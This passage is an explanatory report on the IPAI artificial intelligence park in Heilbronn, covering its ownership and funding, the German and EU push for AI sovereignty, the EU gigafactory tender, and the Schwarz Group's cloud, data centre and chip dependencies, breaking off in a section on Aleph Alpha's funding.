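# IPAI Heilbronn and the German and European push for AI sovereignty

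## What is IPAI, and what would it mean for Europe to be independent in AI?

The Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) is a membership network in Heilbronn, a city of more than 130,000 people in the southern German state of Baden-Württemberg. Its members are companies and public institutions that want to use AI in their products, factories and offices. The name also refers to the campus being built for the network on the city's northern outskirts. The state pays for part of IPAI, but most of the money comes from the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a non-profit company funded by the two chains' profits.

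Politicians and Schwarz executives present IPAI as a contribution to European AI sovereignty. A country or region has AI sovereignty if it can build, run and govern AI without a foreign supplier or government cutting off its access or dictating terms.

### From a ministry's idea to a building site

The state's economics ministry first had the idea for an AI park in 2018, according to IPAI's *Shaping the future of AI together*, and then commissioned a feasibility study. On 1 December 2020 the state cabinet decided to speed the project up, and two days later the ministry opened a competition for the site, with a grant of up to €50 million for the winner. The ministry also wanted to stimulate an economy hurt by the Covid-19 pandemic, according to its portal Wirtschaft Digital BW. Bidders had to offer at least 15 hectares and contribute at least as much of their own money as they would receive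 from the grant.

Four consortia entered, and the state government later described their bids to parliament in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Entscheidung im Wettbewerbsverfahren „Innovationspark KI“* (2021). The bids differed most in their financing. Freiburg planned to borrow, with the city as guarantor. Ulm and Aalen expected to need subsidies for about ten years. Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Tübingen and three other towns jointly proposed a park spread over six sites, with up to €883 million of investment in ten years. A large part of that investment would be in Karlsruhe, where a municipal company would take out most of the loans. Heilbronn proposed a single campus, with its whole share funded privately and a privately financed operating company carrying the commercial risk.

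A jury of twelve met three times by video call and, on 5 July 2021, recommended Heilbronn by a large majority. In its minutes, the jury called the private financing especially secure and argued that one site would allow faster decisions than several. It also liked the bid's focus on selling AI products and on pooling data. The ministry withheld the financing details as business secrets. The cabinet followed the jury's recommendation on 27 July 2021.

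The network began work in 2022 in existing offices, but the campus has taken longer. In 2021 the ministry expected building to start in 2024, and the Heilbronn consortium had promised about 28,000 square metres of usable space by 2025. The Rotterdam architects MVRDV won the design contest in March 2023, and archaeologists then dug along a Roman road on the site. Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke at the groundbreaking on 21 October 2025, according to the official text of his speech, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The first buildings should be ready by the end of 2027.

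### Who owns, runs and pays for it

IPAI consists of three companies. IPAI Management GmbH and the non-profit IPAI Foundation gGmbH run the operation, while IPAI Immobilienmanagement GmbH & Co. KG appears from its name to be the property company. Moritz Gräter has been chief executive since October 2022. The state government named the three companies in a July 2026 reply to a parliamentary question (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 02*, 2026). It said the two operating companies work independently of the state, which neither shares in their profits nor covers their losses.

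It did not name the shareholders. The winning consortium included the city of Heilbronn, its housing company, the foundation and a firm called KI Management GmbH & Co. KG, but Stadt Heilbronn's *Beteiligungsbericht 2024* (2025), the city's register of its holdings, lists no IPAI company. The likely owner is therefore the Schwarz side, but this is an inference that neither government has confirmed.

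The public share of the money is easier to trace. The state committed up to €50 million, nearly all of it for buildings, and the city pays for the roads. The state releases its money in portions, including €5.4 million in December 2022 and about €10.3 million in November 2025. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Land investiert 10,3 Millionen Euro am IPAI*, a reprint of the state's press release, splits the second sum into €10 million for a start-up centre and about €325,000 for a programme to bring more women into the field, which is the only part of IPAI's running activities that the state supports.

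The matching €50 million is usually credited to the foundation alone, as in a caption from the groundbreaking by the picture agency Photo12. But the state government told parliament that the foundation and the Schwarz Group together provide at least as much as the state, and pay for construction and operation on top of that. IPAI also earns some income from services, but the state has no figures for it.

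The total cost of the park is uncertain. Around the groundbreaking, many reports gave €3 billion. The German news agency dpa, in *Heilbronn to become a centre for artificial intelligence* (2025), called this an estimate and did not attribute it to anyone. In the same month, *A bird's eye view of the IPAI* (2025), in the engineering magazine VDE dialog, noted that IPAI had given no total. In July 2026, *Germany's richest man takes on Big Tech* (2026), from the broadcaster DW, still described the costs as undisclosed. The €3 billion is therefore best read as a press figure. If it is roughly right, the state's grant covers less than 2% of the total.

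### Size, members and daily work

IPAI is planned as a circular, car-free district of 30 hectares, about 42 football pitches, for some 5,000 workers. The 2021 bid proposed 23 hectares, a figure that still appears in Fraunhofer IAO's *Scientific support for the development of the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI)*. The planners want offices, laboratories, flats, restaurants, a daycare centre and a cable car into town.

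The network has grown faster than the campus. IPAI's *A Vision Takes Form* (2025) put it at over 80 companies and institutions in July 2025. By November the state ministry counted over 100 members and partners, more than double the number a year earlier, and in July 2026 DW reported around 140 companies and partners. The growth from 80 to 140 is approximate because these counts may not cover the same groups, as "partners" includes firms that sell technology to the members. The network includes SAP, Porsche, Audi, Vodafone, the toolmaker Stihl and many medium-sized firms from the region.

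IPAI says it offers members workspaces, introductions to other members, joint development projects, training programmes and "AI infrastructure services". For now, all of this takes place in IPAI Spaces, a building of 6,500 square metres. Members can book a laboratory there to develop products together, and use other rooms to test prototypes under live conditions and get feedback from other members and the public. They can also attend workshops and closed sessions with specialists. The start-up centre on the new campus will add about 250 desks for young companies that already have a product and want to bring it to market or expand. Some members also have political reasons for joining. Kühn writes in *Together towards the future* that digital sovereignty is one of the aims behind Deutsche Telekom's membership.

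### Does the park train models or run large computers?

No published plan or staff list suggests that IPAI develops its own large language models. Training one takes a sizeable research team and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. IPAI calls itself a platform for applied AI and, according to VDE dialog, sees its job as a bridge between laboratory and factory. Its team page lists about ninety people. Five work in engineering and six in a unit named AI Science & Transformation, while most of the rest look after members, partners, premises, training and communications. This staffing fits an organisation that runs a network rather than one that develops large models.

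In its original plan, the Heilbronn consortium promised a high-performance computing centre by 2025. The centre would follow Gaia-X, a European project for common cloud standards. IPAI still mentions data centres in its description of the campus, but IPAI's *The AI District of the Future* lists none among the first buildings, which are a communications centre, a mobility hub, a restaurant, a "living lab", a high-rise and the start-up centre. Members who need heavy computing can turn to a partner, Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division. It provides cloud services and capacity for AI work, according to Euro Security's *IPAI expands partner network for AI transformation in Europe*.

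Newspaper readers can easily mistake other German AI projects for part of IPAI. GTAI's *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center* reports that the Schwarz Group is building its €11 billion data centre, with room for 100,000 graphics processors, in Lübbenau in eastern Germany. The state government told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2025) that HammerHAI, the state's publicly funded "AI factory" (a supercomputer site that helps companies use AI), belongs to the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart. connAIx, a graduate school for more than 60 doctoral students, is in Heilbronn but is also separate from IPAI. KIT's *connAIx* describes it as a joint venture of three universities that should be complete in 2029.

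### What a country can depend on others for

The European Union relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). That figure covers digital technology in general. An AI service depends on several layers, each with its own suppliers. A hospital that uses an AI program to write discharge letters needs the program, a language model behind it, a cloud service to run the model, a data centre full of servers, and the chips inside those servers. It also needs a legal basis for sending patient data through these systems.

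| Layer | A foreign supplier | How Europe could lose access | Does IPAI work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (US) | Washington restricts exports | No |
| Data centres | Equinix (US), which runs sites in Frankfurt | The owner ends a lease or gives scarce power and space to other customers | Planned for the campus, but not among the first buildings |
| Cloud | Amazon (US) | The provider closes an account to comply with US sanctions | Only through partners |
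| Models | OpenAI (US) | The developer keeps a new model out of Europe, or its government forbids the sale | Not as a developer |
| Applications | Microsoft (US) | The vendor drops a product or raises the price beyond what users can pay | Yes, its main field |
| Law over the data | Google (US) | A European court strikes down the rules for sending personal data to the US | In part, through studies and an ethics programme |

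Some of these risks are closer than others. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI accelerators, the chips used for training and running models, to more than half of the EU's member states, including Poland and Austria. Germany was exempt, and the US withdrew the rule in May before it took effect. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that the European Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American chip firms AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for planned European data centres. Such letters help in a shortage but do little against an export ban, which the companies would have to obey.

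Among AI models, one example is Meta's Llama 3.2. In 2024 Meta licensed the versions that could process images to developers in most of the world, but not to companies based in the EU. Meta was complaining about European regulation at the time.

The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off would hurt. Chips already in a European data centre keep working after an export ban; the damage comes later, when competitors elsewhere move to the next generation. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, can keep running its copy. Access to a cloud account, or to a model that the developer runs on its own servers, can end on the day of the cut-off. A European buyer who fears a sudden cut-off will therefore worry first about cloud services and hosted models, although chips may be harder to replace.

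Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data in its control, wherever the servers are. Amazon, whose cloud business earned $135 billion in 2025 according to DW, runs some of that business from data centres in Frankfurt. Servers there can be subject to both US and German law. European court rulings can also disrupt the use of American services. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement then in force for sending personal data to the United States, and many European users of American services had to find another legal basis for the transfers or stop them.

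Baden-Württemberg offers an example of independence in the upper layers, through a state project separate from IPAI. Officials, teachers and police there use an AI application called F13, which the state develops as open-source software with other public bodies and can run itself. The state told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that sensitive files may not go to commercial cloud services, which rules those services out for most administrative work. Development cost the state €755,000 in 2024 and about €1.2 million in 2025. The state estimates that the usual commercial product would cost about €26 a month for each of some 51,500 workstations, or €1.34 million a month. Comparing these figures overstates the saving, because the development figures exclude F13's operating costs and whatever the other public bodies spend. F13 also needs models and chips, so the state has gained control of the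 program and the data without becoming independent in every layer.

IPAI works mostly in that application layer. If a machine builder develops an inspection tool in Heilbronn on top of an American model, the tool is German but still depends on the American model. On the legal side, IPAI can only do preparatory work. The IPAI Foundation wants to set out an ethical framework for AI, and researchers at Fraunhofer IAO support the park with studies on data pooling and on how to certify AI applications.

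IPAI's link to AI models is financial. The business magazine Capital, quoted in the parliamentary question of 2026, reported that Dieter Schwarz had invested through IPAI in Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, in a round announced as $500 million in late 2023. Capital complained that financing on that scale had never been provided. Two Fraunhofer institutes are also setting up a centre in Heilbronn in 2026 to design chips for AI and with the help of AI. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds the centre, which will work closely with IPAI's network, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Fraunhofer HNFIZ adds integrated circuits for and with AI*. However, the centre belongs to Fraunhofer, and being able to design chips is still far from being able to manufacture them.

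## What do politicians expect of IPAI, and how is it tied to German and EU strategy?

Chancellor Friedrich Merz expects IPAI to help German companies turn AI research into products, and has presented the park as part of a push for technological sovereignty. Its formal ties to German and EU strategy are weaker than this suggests. As far as the state government's accounts to parliament show, IPAI's public money comes from Baden-Württemberg and the city of Heilbronn. The EU programme that Merz linked to the park supports AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres run by industry. IPAI is connected to that programme mainly through the Schwarz Group, which pays for much of the park and has shown interest in building a gigafactory.

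### The chancellor's speech in Heilbronn

At the groundbreaking on 21 October 2025, Merz spoke mostly about industrial policy. He compared the park to Menlo Park, the New Jersey laboratory where Thomas Edison developed the light bulb. He said Germany has excellent basic research and a strong industrial base but does not connect them well enough, and that IPAI's task is to close this gap by turning AI into innovation and growth for the whole German economy. He told the founders they had the chance to create the "application-oriented AI innovation platform for Europe".

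He also linked the park to geopolitics. In his view, the world is going through probably the largest shift of political and economic power in a hundred years, and a new conflict is breaking out between authoritarian regimes and free societies. He argued that Germany and Europe therefore had to become "technologically more sovereign" quickly. He did not say which technologies Europe should be able to make itself or how to measure progress.

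He also did not name American or Chinese AI suppliers as the problem. The only technology company from either country that he mentioned was Microsoft, which he cited with approval. Its chief had told him in Davos that Germans did not know what a treasure they had in their medium-sized companies and the data these companies hold, and that they only had to make better use of it together. This supports the case for IPAI as a place where companies share data and develop applications. It is weaker support for sovereignty, because Microsoft sells cloud and AI services for this kind of work. A machine builder that analyses its data with Microsoft's tools may become more dependent on Microsoft even if it becomes more productive.

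The European Commission has been more direct about the dependence. In a report to the European Parliament, it warned that European businesses and authorities "will continue to rely on US AI providers" if nothing changes (quoted in Shelton, 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). It also mentioned foreign access to data and interruptions to cloud services.

Merz listed reforms that would help companies everywhere, including tax cuts, less bureaucracy, a strategy for start-ups and a deeper European capital market, but he offered IPAI no federal money. The reform most relevant to IPAI may be a planned federal law on experiments, which would allow "real-world laboratories" where companies can test products under exceptions from the normal rules. The campus will have laboratories for testing AI in this way, but test sites in other cities could also use the law.

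State and city politicians have had more local aims, such as helping the economy recover from the pandemic. The state's grant and Heilbronn's spending on roads under Mayor Harry Mergel are small compared with the private funding, but unlike speeches, they are binding commitments.

### Do federal or EU programmes name or fund IPAI?

Merz based much of what he said on the 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU, CSU and SPD, and quoted its aim that Germany should become a leading AI nation. The three parties also promised to strengthen Germany as a location for data centres, support clusters and regional sites, and bring at least one European AI gigafactory to the country. Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025), a parliamentary question from the opposition AfD with the federal government's answer, reproduces the passage on data centres but mentions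 neither IPAI nor Heilbronn.

The Hightech Agenda, the government's research and innovation programme, aims for value creation, competitiveness and sovereignty. It concentrates on six key technologies, with AI first. The federal research ministry under Dorothee Bär leads the work together with the states. The government also wants business and the state to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on research and development each year by 2030. Merz said Baden-Württemberg already spends 5.7%. He described the Agenda's first large measure as a strategy for microelectronics, and did not give IPAI a role in the Agenda or a share of its budget. The park fits the programme's aims well, and its members can apply for federal research grants, but so can companies elsewhere.

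Merz announced the Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Heilbronn, as a starting point for more joint European projects. The summit took place in Berlin in mid-November 2025, and its known link to Heilbronn is the Schwarz Group. Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, said at the summit that his company had teamed up with Deutsche Telekom "to bring the Gigafactory to Germany", according to heise's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*.

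The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 set out the EU's computing programmes. According to the AfD's question, these consist of at least 13 AI factories by 2026, with €10 billion of support, and up to five gigafactories, with €20 billion. IPAI is neither an AI factory nor a gigafactory, because it has no large computer of its own.

IPAI therefore has a formal link to the state, which pays part of its building costs, and a looser link to Berlin and Brussels through shared aims. Merz said that gigafactories go "Hand in Hand" with the vision of the park because companies need computing capacity to develop and use advanced AI models. IPAI's members could become customers of a gigafactory, but they would not need IPAI for this. Under EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), public and private users resident in any participating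 state can use the computing power.

Merz also thanked the Schwarz Group for its expression of interest in a gigafactory and called its commitment exemplary. Ten weeks earlier, his government had told the Bundestag that it had not tried to influence which German companies came forward, and that doing so would be inappropriate. His thanks did not formally contradict this, since EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, runs the selection. But they show that political support for the park can easily extend to its main investor's data centre plans.

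### What the EU is offering

EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026, seeking consortia of companies, public bodies and investors to build and run up to seven sites. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", as Shelton reports.

The tender has two parts, called lots. Börse Online gives the EU's contribution to each site, and *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, gives the minimum number of AI accelerators.

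| | Lot 1 (medium sites) | Lot 2 (large sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI accelerators per site | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Processors compared with Europe's strongest AI factory | At least 3 times | At least 4 times |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
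| EU money for the whole lot | Up to €2 billion | Up to €3 billion |
| Deadline for bids, as of early December 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

If EuroHPC fills all seven places, the EU will pay up to €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. Member states would roughly match this €5 billion, and private investors would add at least €20 billion, giving the €30 billion total in many headlines.

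Only a small part of that sum is secure. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, the amount needed for phase one, and expects member states to match it. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that the chips will still be American. The rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs member states' agreement. A company bidding now must therefore plan a site with four fifths of the possible EU support still uncertain.

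The EU and 18 member states, including Germany, will provide public money by buying computing time from the operators, rather than through a conventional building grant. EuroHPC calls this acting as an "anchor customer". Having a guaranteed buyer makes it easier for an operator to borrow from banks. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU law behind the programme, Regulation 2026/150, also allowed direct contributions to the investment. It cites a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion for each gigafactory. In August 2025 the estimate was €3–5 billion, and the federal government expected investors to pay about two thirds of it.

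That government expected such a site to bring only modest gains in independence. It told the Deutscher Bundestag that gigafactories could give customers an additional option if they want more trustworthy and secure computing than competitors provide, and that this would add to European sovereignty. Under the conditions known at the time, only companies based in the EU could be operators, but the government thought complete independence from non-EU suppliers probably could not sensibly be achieved. The Commission has since acted on much the same assumption. Its letters of intent with American chip companies are part of how it is implementing the recent EU–US trade agreement, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

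The timetable has slipped several times. In August 2025 the federal government expected the winners to be known by mid-2026, but the tender opened only after that. Bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was only a weak sign of disinterest, because companies often submit bids of this size at the last moment.

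On 5 November EuroHPC gave the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money, but kept the 3 December deadline for the large sites. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), all bidders, including those who had already finished, also had to resubmit their tenders for technical reasons. At the end of November EuroHPC moved the large sites' deadline again, to 30 December, to give bidders time to prepare. El Derecho reports that the Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and for construction to begin that year. This leaves little time for the evaluation after the medium sites' February deadline.

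### From one German bid to several

The German companies Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Group, SAP, Siemens and the cloud provider Ionos first tried to bid together, but in the summer of 2025 they failed to agree on a joint proposal. According to Börse Online, one reason was that SAP and Siemens had shown very little interest in taking part.

Telekom and Schwarz then tried again together. In late 2025, heise summarised a Handelsblatt report, based on six people familiar with the matter, that the two companies were in advanced talks. Their chief executives, Timotheus Höttges of Telekom and Gerd Chrzanowski of Schwarz, had started the talks, and the Canadian investor Brookfield was a possible source of finance. There was no formal agreement. Schumann's remark at the Berlin summit made the partnership sound more settled than it was, while Telekom would confirm only its own interest in a leading role.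 Federal Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger hoped the gigafactory project would bring a breakthrough and said Germany and Europe should help shape AI instead of just watching.

By the time the tender opened, the companies were no longer acting together. Börse Online listed Telekom, Schwarz Digits, and Ionos with the construction company Hochtief as separate contenders, along with smaller firms such as Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria. A week later, the Düsseldorf cloud provider Polarise announced it would join a consortium, according to APA-OTS's *Polarise plant Teilnahme an EU-Ausschreibung für die Errichtung europäischer KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

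These companies are probably competing for very few places. EuroHPC JU will support at most seven gigafactories and expects them to be in at least seven member states, so Germany can expect one unless some of them spread across borders. The federal government wants "at least one", which is close to the most that the plan allows.

In October 2026, Hochtief was preparing to apply for one of the large sites and was talking to Vodafone about a partnership, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht: Hochtief plant Bewerbung für KI-Gigafactory-Förderung* (2026), which cited Handelsblatt. On 3 December, Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht: Vodafone und Ionos verlassen KI-Rechenzentren-Konsortium* (2026) reported that both Vodafone and Ionos had left the consortium, according to three insiders who spoke to Handelsblatt. The companies declined to comment, and it is unclear whether Hochtief will continue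 with other partners.

Spain's national government and the government of Catalonia belong to a single consortium with the bank Santander, the telecoms company Telefónica, the software firm Multiverse Computing and ACS, the construction group that owns Hochtief. The German federal government, by contrast, described a gigafactory as essentially a commercial service, left the choice of site to the operators and let companies compete. Competition may produce a better bid, but it also divides the customers, capital and expertise that a single German consortium could have combined.

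### Telekom's objections to the terms

Höttges explained Telekom's hesitation at a press conference in November 2026. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* quotes him as "somewhat disappointed" with the European tender. He objected that operators could fill too little of a gigafactory with paying customers. The original idea had been a utilisation of 30 to 35 percent, he said, but this applied only to the computing part, and operators could reach 10 to 15 percent at most. They would also have to reserve 60 percent of capacity for public bodies, leaving them with high costs for idle machines. He said Telekom's investors could not finance this at present.

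Höttges did not explain how he arrived at 10 to 15 percent. A data centre with enough commercial customers could run at a higher rate, so he probably meant the share of the site that guaranteed public purchases would fill. The original figure of 30 to 35 percent supports this reading, since the EU had earlier planned to finance up to 35 percent of a gigafactory's cost. If so, public buyers would reserve 60 percent of the capacity but pay for at most a quarter of that. The operator would have to cover the cost of the rest of the reserved capacity, 45 to 50 percent of the site, which it could not freely sell to companies.

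This point is central to EuroHPC's model. An anchor customer lowers the risk for investors if it pays for the capacity it reserves, but raises it if it only keeps the option to use that capacity. Telekom has an interest in better terms, and Höttges was speaking before the bid deadline. But his company has some experience, because the AI data centre it opened in Munich in February is sold out. He said power and land were not the limiting factors. That makes the tender conditions harder to dismiss as an excuse, although filling a site with at least 75,000 accelerators would be a much larger task than filling the one in Munich, which started with about 10,000.

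There is no sign so far that EuroHPC has changed the terms in response. A few days before Höttges spoke, it moved the deadline for the medium sites but stressed that the content of the tender documents remained the same. It later extended the deadline for the large sites, which helps a company still looking for partners but does not solve the problem of idle capacity.

Höttges has not ruled out a bid. He said that Germany urgently needs one or more gigafactories, but that Telekom does not need one itself and wants to build one only if it can make money. Telekom had not decided whether to invest. If it goes ahead, it would prefer a site in Bavaria, which would take the project away from Heilbronn's state.

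### Has Schwarz submitted a bid?

No public source confirms whether Schwarz has submitted a bid, or for which site. The group sent Brussels a non-binding expression of interest in 2025, and Börse Online listed Schwarz Digits among the contenders in July 2026 without naming a location. Schwarz could still apply for a large or medium site.

Lübbenau in Brandenburg would be an obvious candidate, because the data centre Schwarz is already building there has room for the minimum number of AI accelerators required for a large gigafactory. But Schwarz announced that investment before the tender opened and did not make it conditional on winning. In August 2026 the group also announced plans for a data centre in the north-eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, costing up to €5.6 billion by 2033. The group's press release, *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern und Unternehmen der Schwarz Gruppe schließen wegweisende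 Partnerschaft* (APA-OTS, 2026), promises cloud and AI services under German law and presents the project as a contribution to digital sovereignty. In November, *Schwarz-Gruppe baut Rechenzentren in Deutschland aus* (2026) reported that the group was counting on further data centres to make Germany more independent.

Schwarz therefore has reasons to build with or without EU support. If it wins EU support for a gigafactory, the money will go to a data centre operator and its partners. IPAI would benefit only indirectly, because its members would have more computing capacity and its main investor would have a larger AI business.

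## What do Schwarz Group's executives promise, and how independent is their technology?

Schwarz executives promise companies and public authorities a European alternative to American and Chinese cloud and AI services. The group is most independent in cloud services and data centres, which it owns and runs under German law. It is less independent in AI models, because the German developer it backed has agreed to become part of a Canadian company. It is least independent in chips, which it will almost certainly have to buy from an American supplier.

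### What they say, and about which project

Bernd Wagner, who runs the cloud business and sales at Schwarz Digits, makes the broadest claims. "We want to restore Europe's ability to act," he told DW in July 2026, referring to Schwarz Digits, not IPAI. In the same interview he predicted that the Heilbronn region would soon be the largest AI hub in Europe, with Schwarz Digits at its centre. This prediction blurs the distinction between the company and the park, since a regional hub would include IPAI and its members.

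In May 2025 Schwarz Digits announced that it would develop its cloud service, STACKIT, into a German "hyperscaler", a term for the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google. Christian Müller, one of its two chief executives, said that companies moving their central business processes to the cloud had mostly had to choose providers from outside the EU, and that Schwarz Digits could now offer a European alternative, according to the company's *TECH Conference 2025* (2025). In April 2026 he and the other chief executive, Rolf Schumann, called AI infrastructure "a strategic necessity" in Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026).

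Gerd Chrzanowski, who heads the whole group, has set a less demanding standard. In autumn 2025, speaking about Europe's place in the world rather than about the park, he said that this was no time to go it alone and that Europe needed partnerships "on an equal footing", according to Hannover Messe's *Europe wakes up* (2025). By this standard, a European company may depend on a foreign partner as long as the partner also depends on it.

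At the park's groundbreaking, Reinhold Geilsdörfer, who chairs the management of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, promised an open ecosystem connecting research, business and society that would help people and companies shape the digital transformation (Nemitz, 2025, *Groundbreaking ceremony for IPAI CAMPUS in Heilbronn*). IPAI, led by chief executive Moritz Gräter, claims to be a platform for applied AI. Geilsdörfer could keep his promise, and IPAI could be such a platform, even if every member used American software. The park's best-known members, such as SAP, Porsche and Vodafone, are European, but many companies like them are large customers of American cloud providers.

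### STACKIT and its customers

For years, Schwarz Digits mainly ran the IT of the group's supermarkets, about 14,500 worldwide. It now sells the same kind of service to others. DW lists the Dutch government, several German ministries and the German Football Association among its customers and partners.

STACKIT's main attraction for a ministry is legal. It belongs to a German group and runs from data centres in Europe, so the US government cannot obtain its customers' files simply by sending an order to an American parent company. American authorities still have some leverage over the group because Lidl runs supermarkets in the United States, but their claim to STACKIT's data is much weaker than their claim to Amazon's.

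Schwarz Digits also argues that companies using non-European AI models cannot rule out their knowledge reaching competitors when those models are trained. This argument is less convincing because the large American suppliers usually promise business customers contractually not to train on their data.

Schwarz is the most important customer of its own cloud service, STACKIT. Schumann said in 2025 that the group was moving all its business management software, which handles tasks such as purchasing and accounting, to an SAP system on STACKIT. A STACKIT failure would therefore hurt Lidl and Kaufland too, which should reassure other customers. But the group still uses American software. In November 2024 it agreed to adopt Google's office programs for its staff, with encryption meant to prevent Google from reading the contents. Even with encryption, Google could raise prices or end the service.

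Schwarz Digits is also small. According to DW, it earned €2.2 billion across all its activities last year, while Amazon's cloud business alone earned $135 billion, more than fifty times as much at 2026 exchange rates. A large provider can spread the cost of developing new services over many more customers, so a company that leaves Amazon for STACKIT may find fewer ready-made tools and have to build some itself.

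When DW asked whether Schwarz Digits could compete, Wagner replied that it was "here to stay" and that Europe's urgent need for independent IT would create opportunities. The parent company's finances may be a stronger reason to think it can compete. The Schwarz Group had revenue of nearly €185 billion last year, so it can support a cloud business for much longer than an ordinary start-up's investors would.

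### The data centres in Lübbenau and Dummerstorf

The group's largest investment is the €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, on the site of a former lignite power station. GTAI says the plans include six buildings on 13 hectares. Hannover Messe expects the site to provide up to 200 megawatts of power from 2027 and to hold up to 100,000 graphics processors "in the future".

Those two figures are consistent only if almost the whole site is used for AI. Splitting 200 megawatts among 100,000 processors gives each one 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networks, which is about what a processor in current AI systems needs. That would leave little power for ordinary cloud servers and storage. The figure of 100,000 is therefore best understood as an upper limit, which Schwarz may reach years after the opening or not at all.

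It is also unclear how much of this capacity other companies will be able to rent. Müller said at the groundbreaking that the centre would primarily serve the group's own needs, but would also offer storage and computing power to external customers. A retailer with thousands of shops can use a great deal of computing to forecast demand, plan deliveries and run its online business. This internal demand makes the investment less risky for Schwarz, but it also means Lübbenau will add less computing power for the rest of German industry than the headline figure suggests.

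Schwarz Group plans to build its Mecklenburg-Vorpommern data centre in Dummerstorf, near Rostock on the Baltic coast. Schwarz Gruppe's *Geplante Milliarden-Investition in Infrastruktur und Digitalisierung* gives a budget of "up to" €5.6 billion by 2033, which lets the group build less if demand is lower than expected.

Schwarz owns both sites, which makes it independent in this layer. A foreign landlord can't evict it, and American cloud companies don't decide who gets the space. Neither site belongs to IPAI, and both are hundreds of kilometres from Heilbronn.

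### Whose chips go in?

Schwarz has not publicly named the supplier of the processors for Lübbenau. Nvidia is by far the most likely, since it dominates the market for AI accelerators and no European company sells a comparable product in large numbers. The processors would also have to come through Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

A US export ban would hurt Schwarz once it needed replacement chips. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a data centre that opens in 2027 will probably need newer ones by the early 2030s. Supply can be tight even without a ban. Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, estimated in 2025 that about 70% of the AI chips available worldwide stay in the United States, Hannover Messe reports.

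In November 2026 Schwarz Digits signed a memorandum of understanding with Bull, a French supercomputer maker. Stan (2026) reports in *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* that Bull would build servers at its factory in Angers and cool them with its own liquid cooling system, while Schwarz would contribute STACKIT. The companies also want to design servers together and sell Bull's AI platform through STACKIT. Wagner said the partnership showed that Europe could innovate "entirely on its own terms".

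That is an exaggeration when it comes to the hardware. Building a server in Europe puts its assembly, cooling and maintenance under European control and lets a buyer check more easily what is inside, but it doesn't make the processors European. Bull also built JUPITER, Germany's most powerful supercomputer, using AI processors from Nvidia. Such a memorandum is also usually a statement of intent that either company can abandon.

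Fraunhofer's new chip design centre in Heilbronn will not soon provide a replacement for the processors in Lübbenau. Designing a chip takes years, and the plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older generations of chips, mainly for cars and industry. The centre could train engineers and produce specialised chips for machines or sensors, which would be useful to IPAI's members.

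No Chinese supplier appears in the announcements about Lübbenau, Bull or STACKIT, so in practice Schwarz depends mainly on the United States and Taiwan for hardware.

### How Aleph Alpha gave up large models

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was for several years Germany's best hope for a large language model of its own. In 2023 IPAI announced a partnership with the company, which had developed the Luminous model as an alternative to ChatGPT, according to GTAI's *Heilbronn Seeks to Become Europe’s Biggest AI Ecosystem*. For a time, IPAI had a partner that trained large models.

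Schwarz, Bosch, SAP and the American computer maker HPE were among the investors in Aleph Alpha's $500 million round later that year. But part of the total consisted of research, business and licensing commitments, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* explains. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Aleph Alpha's venture funding at about $126 million. The gap helps explain Capital's complaint about the missing money, and it left Aleph Alpha with far less to spend on training than its American rivals.

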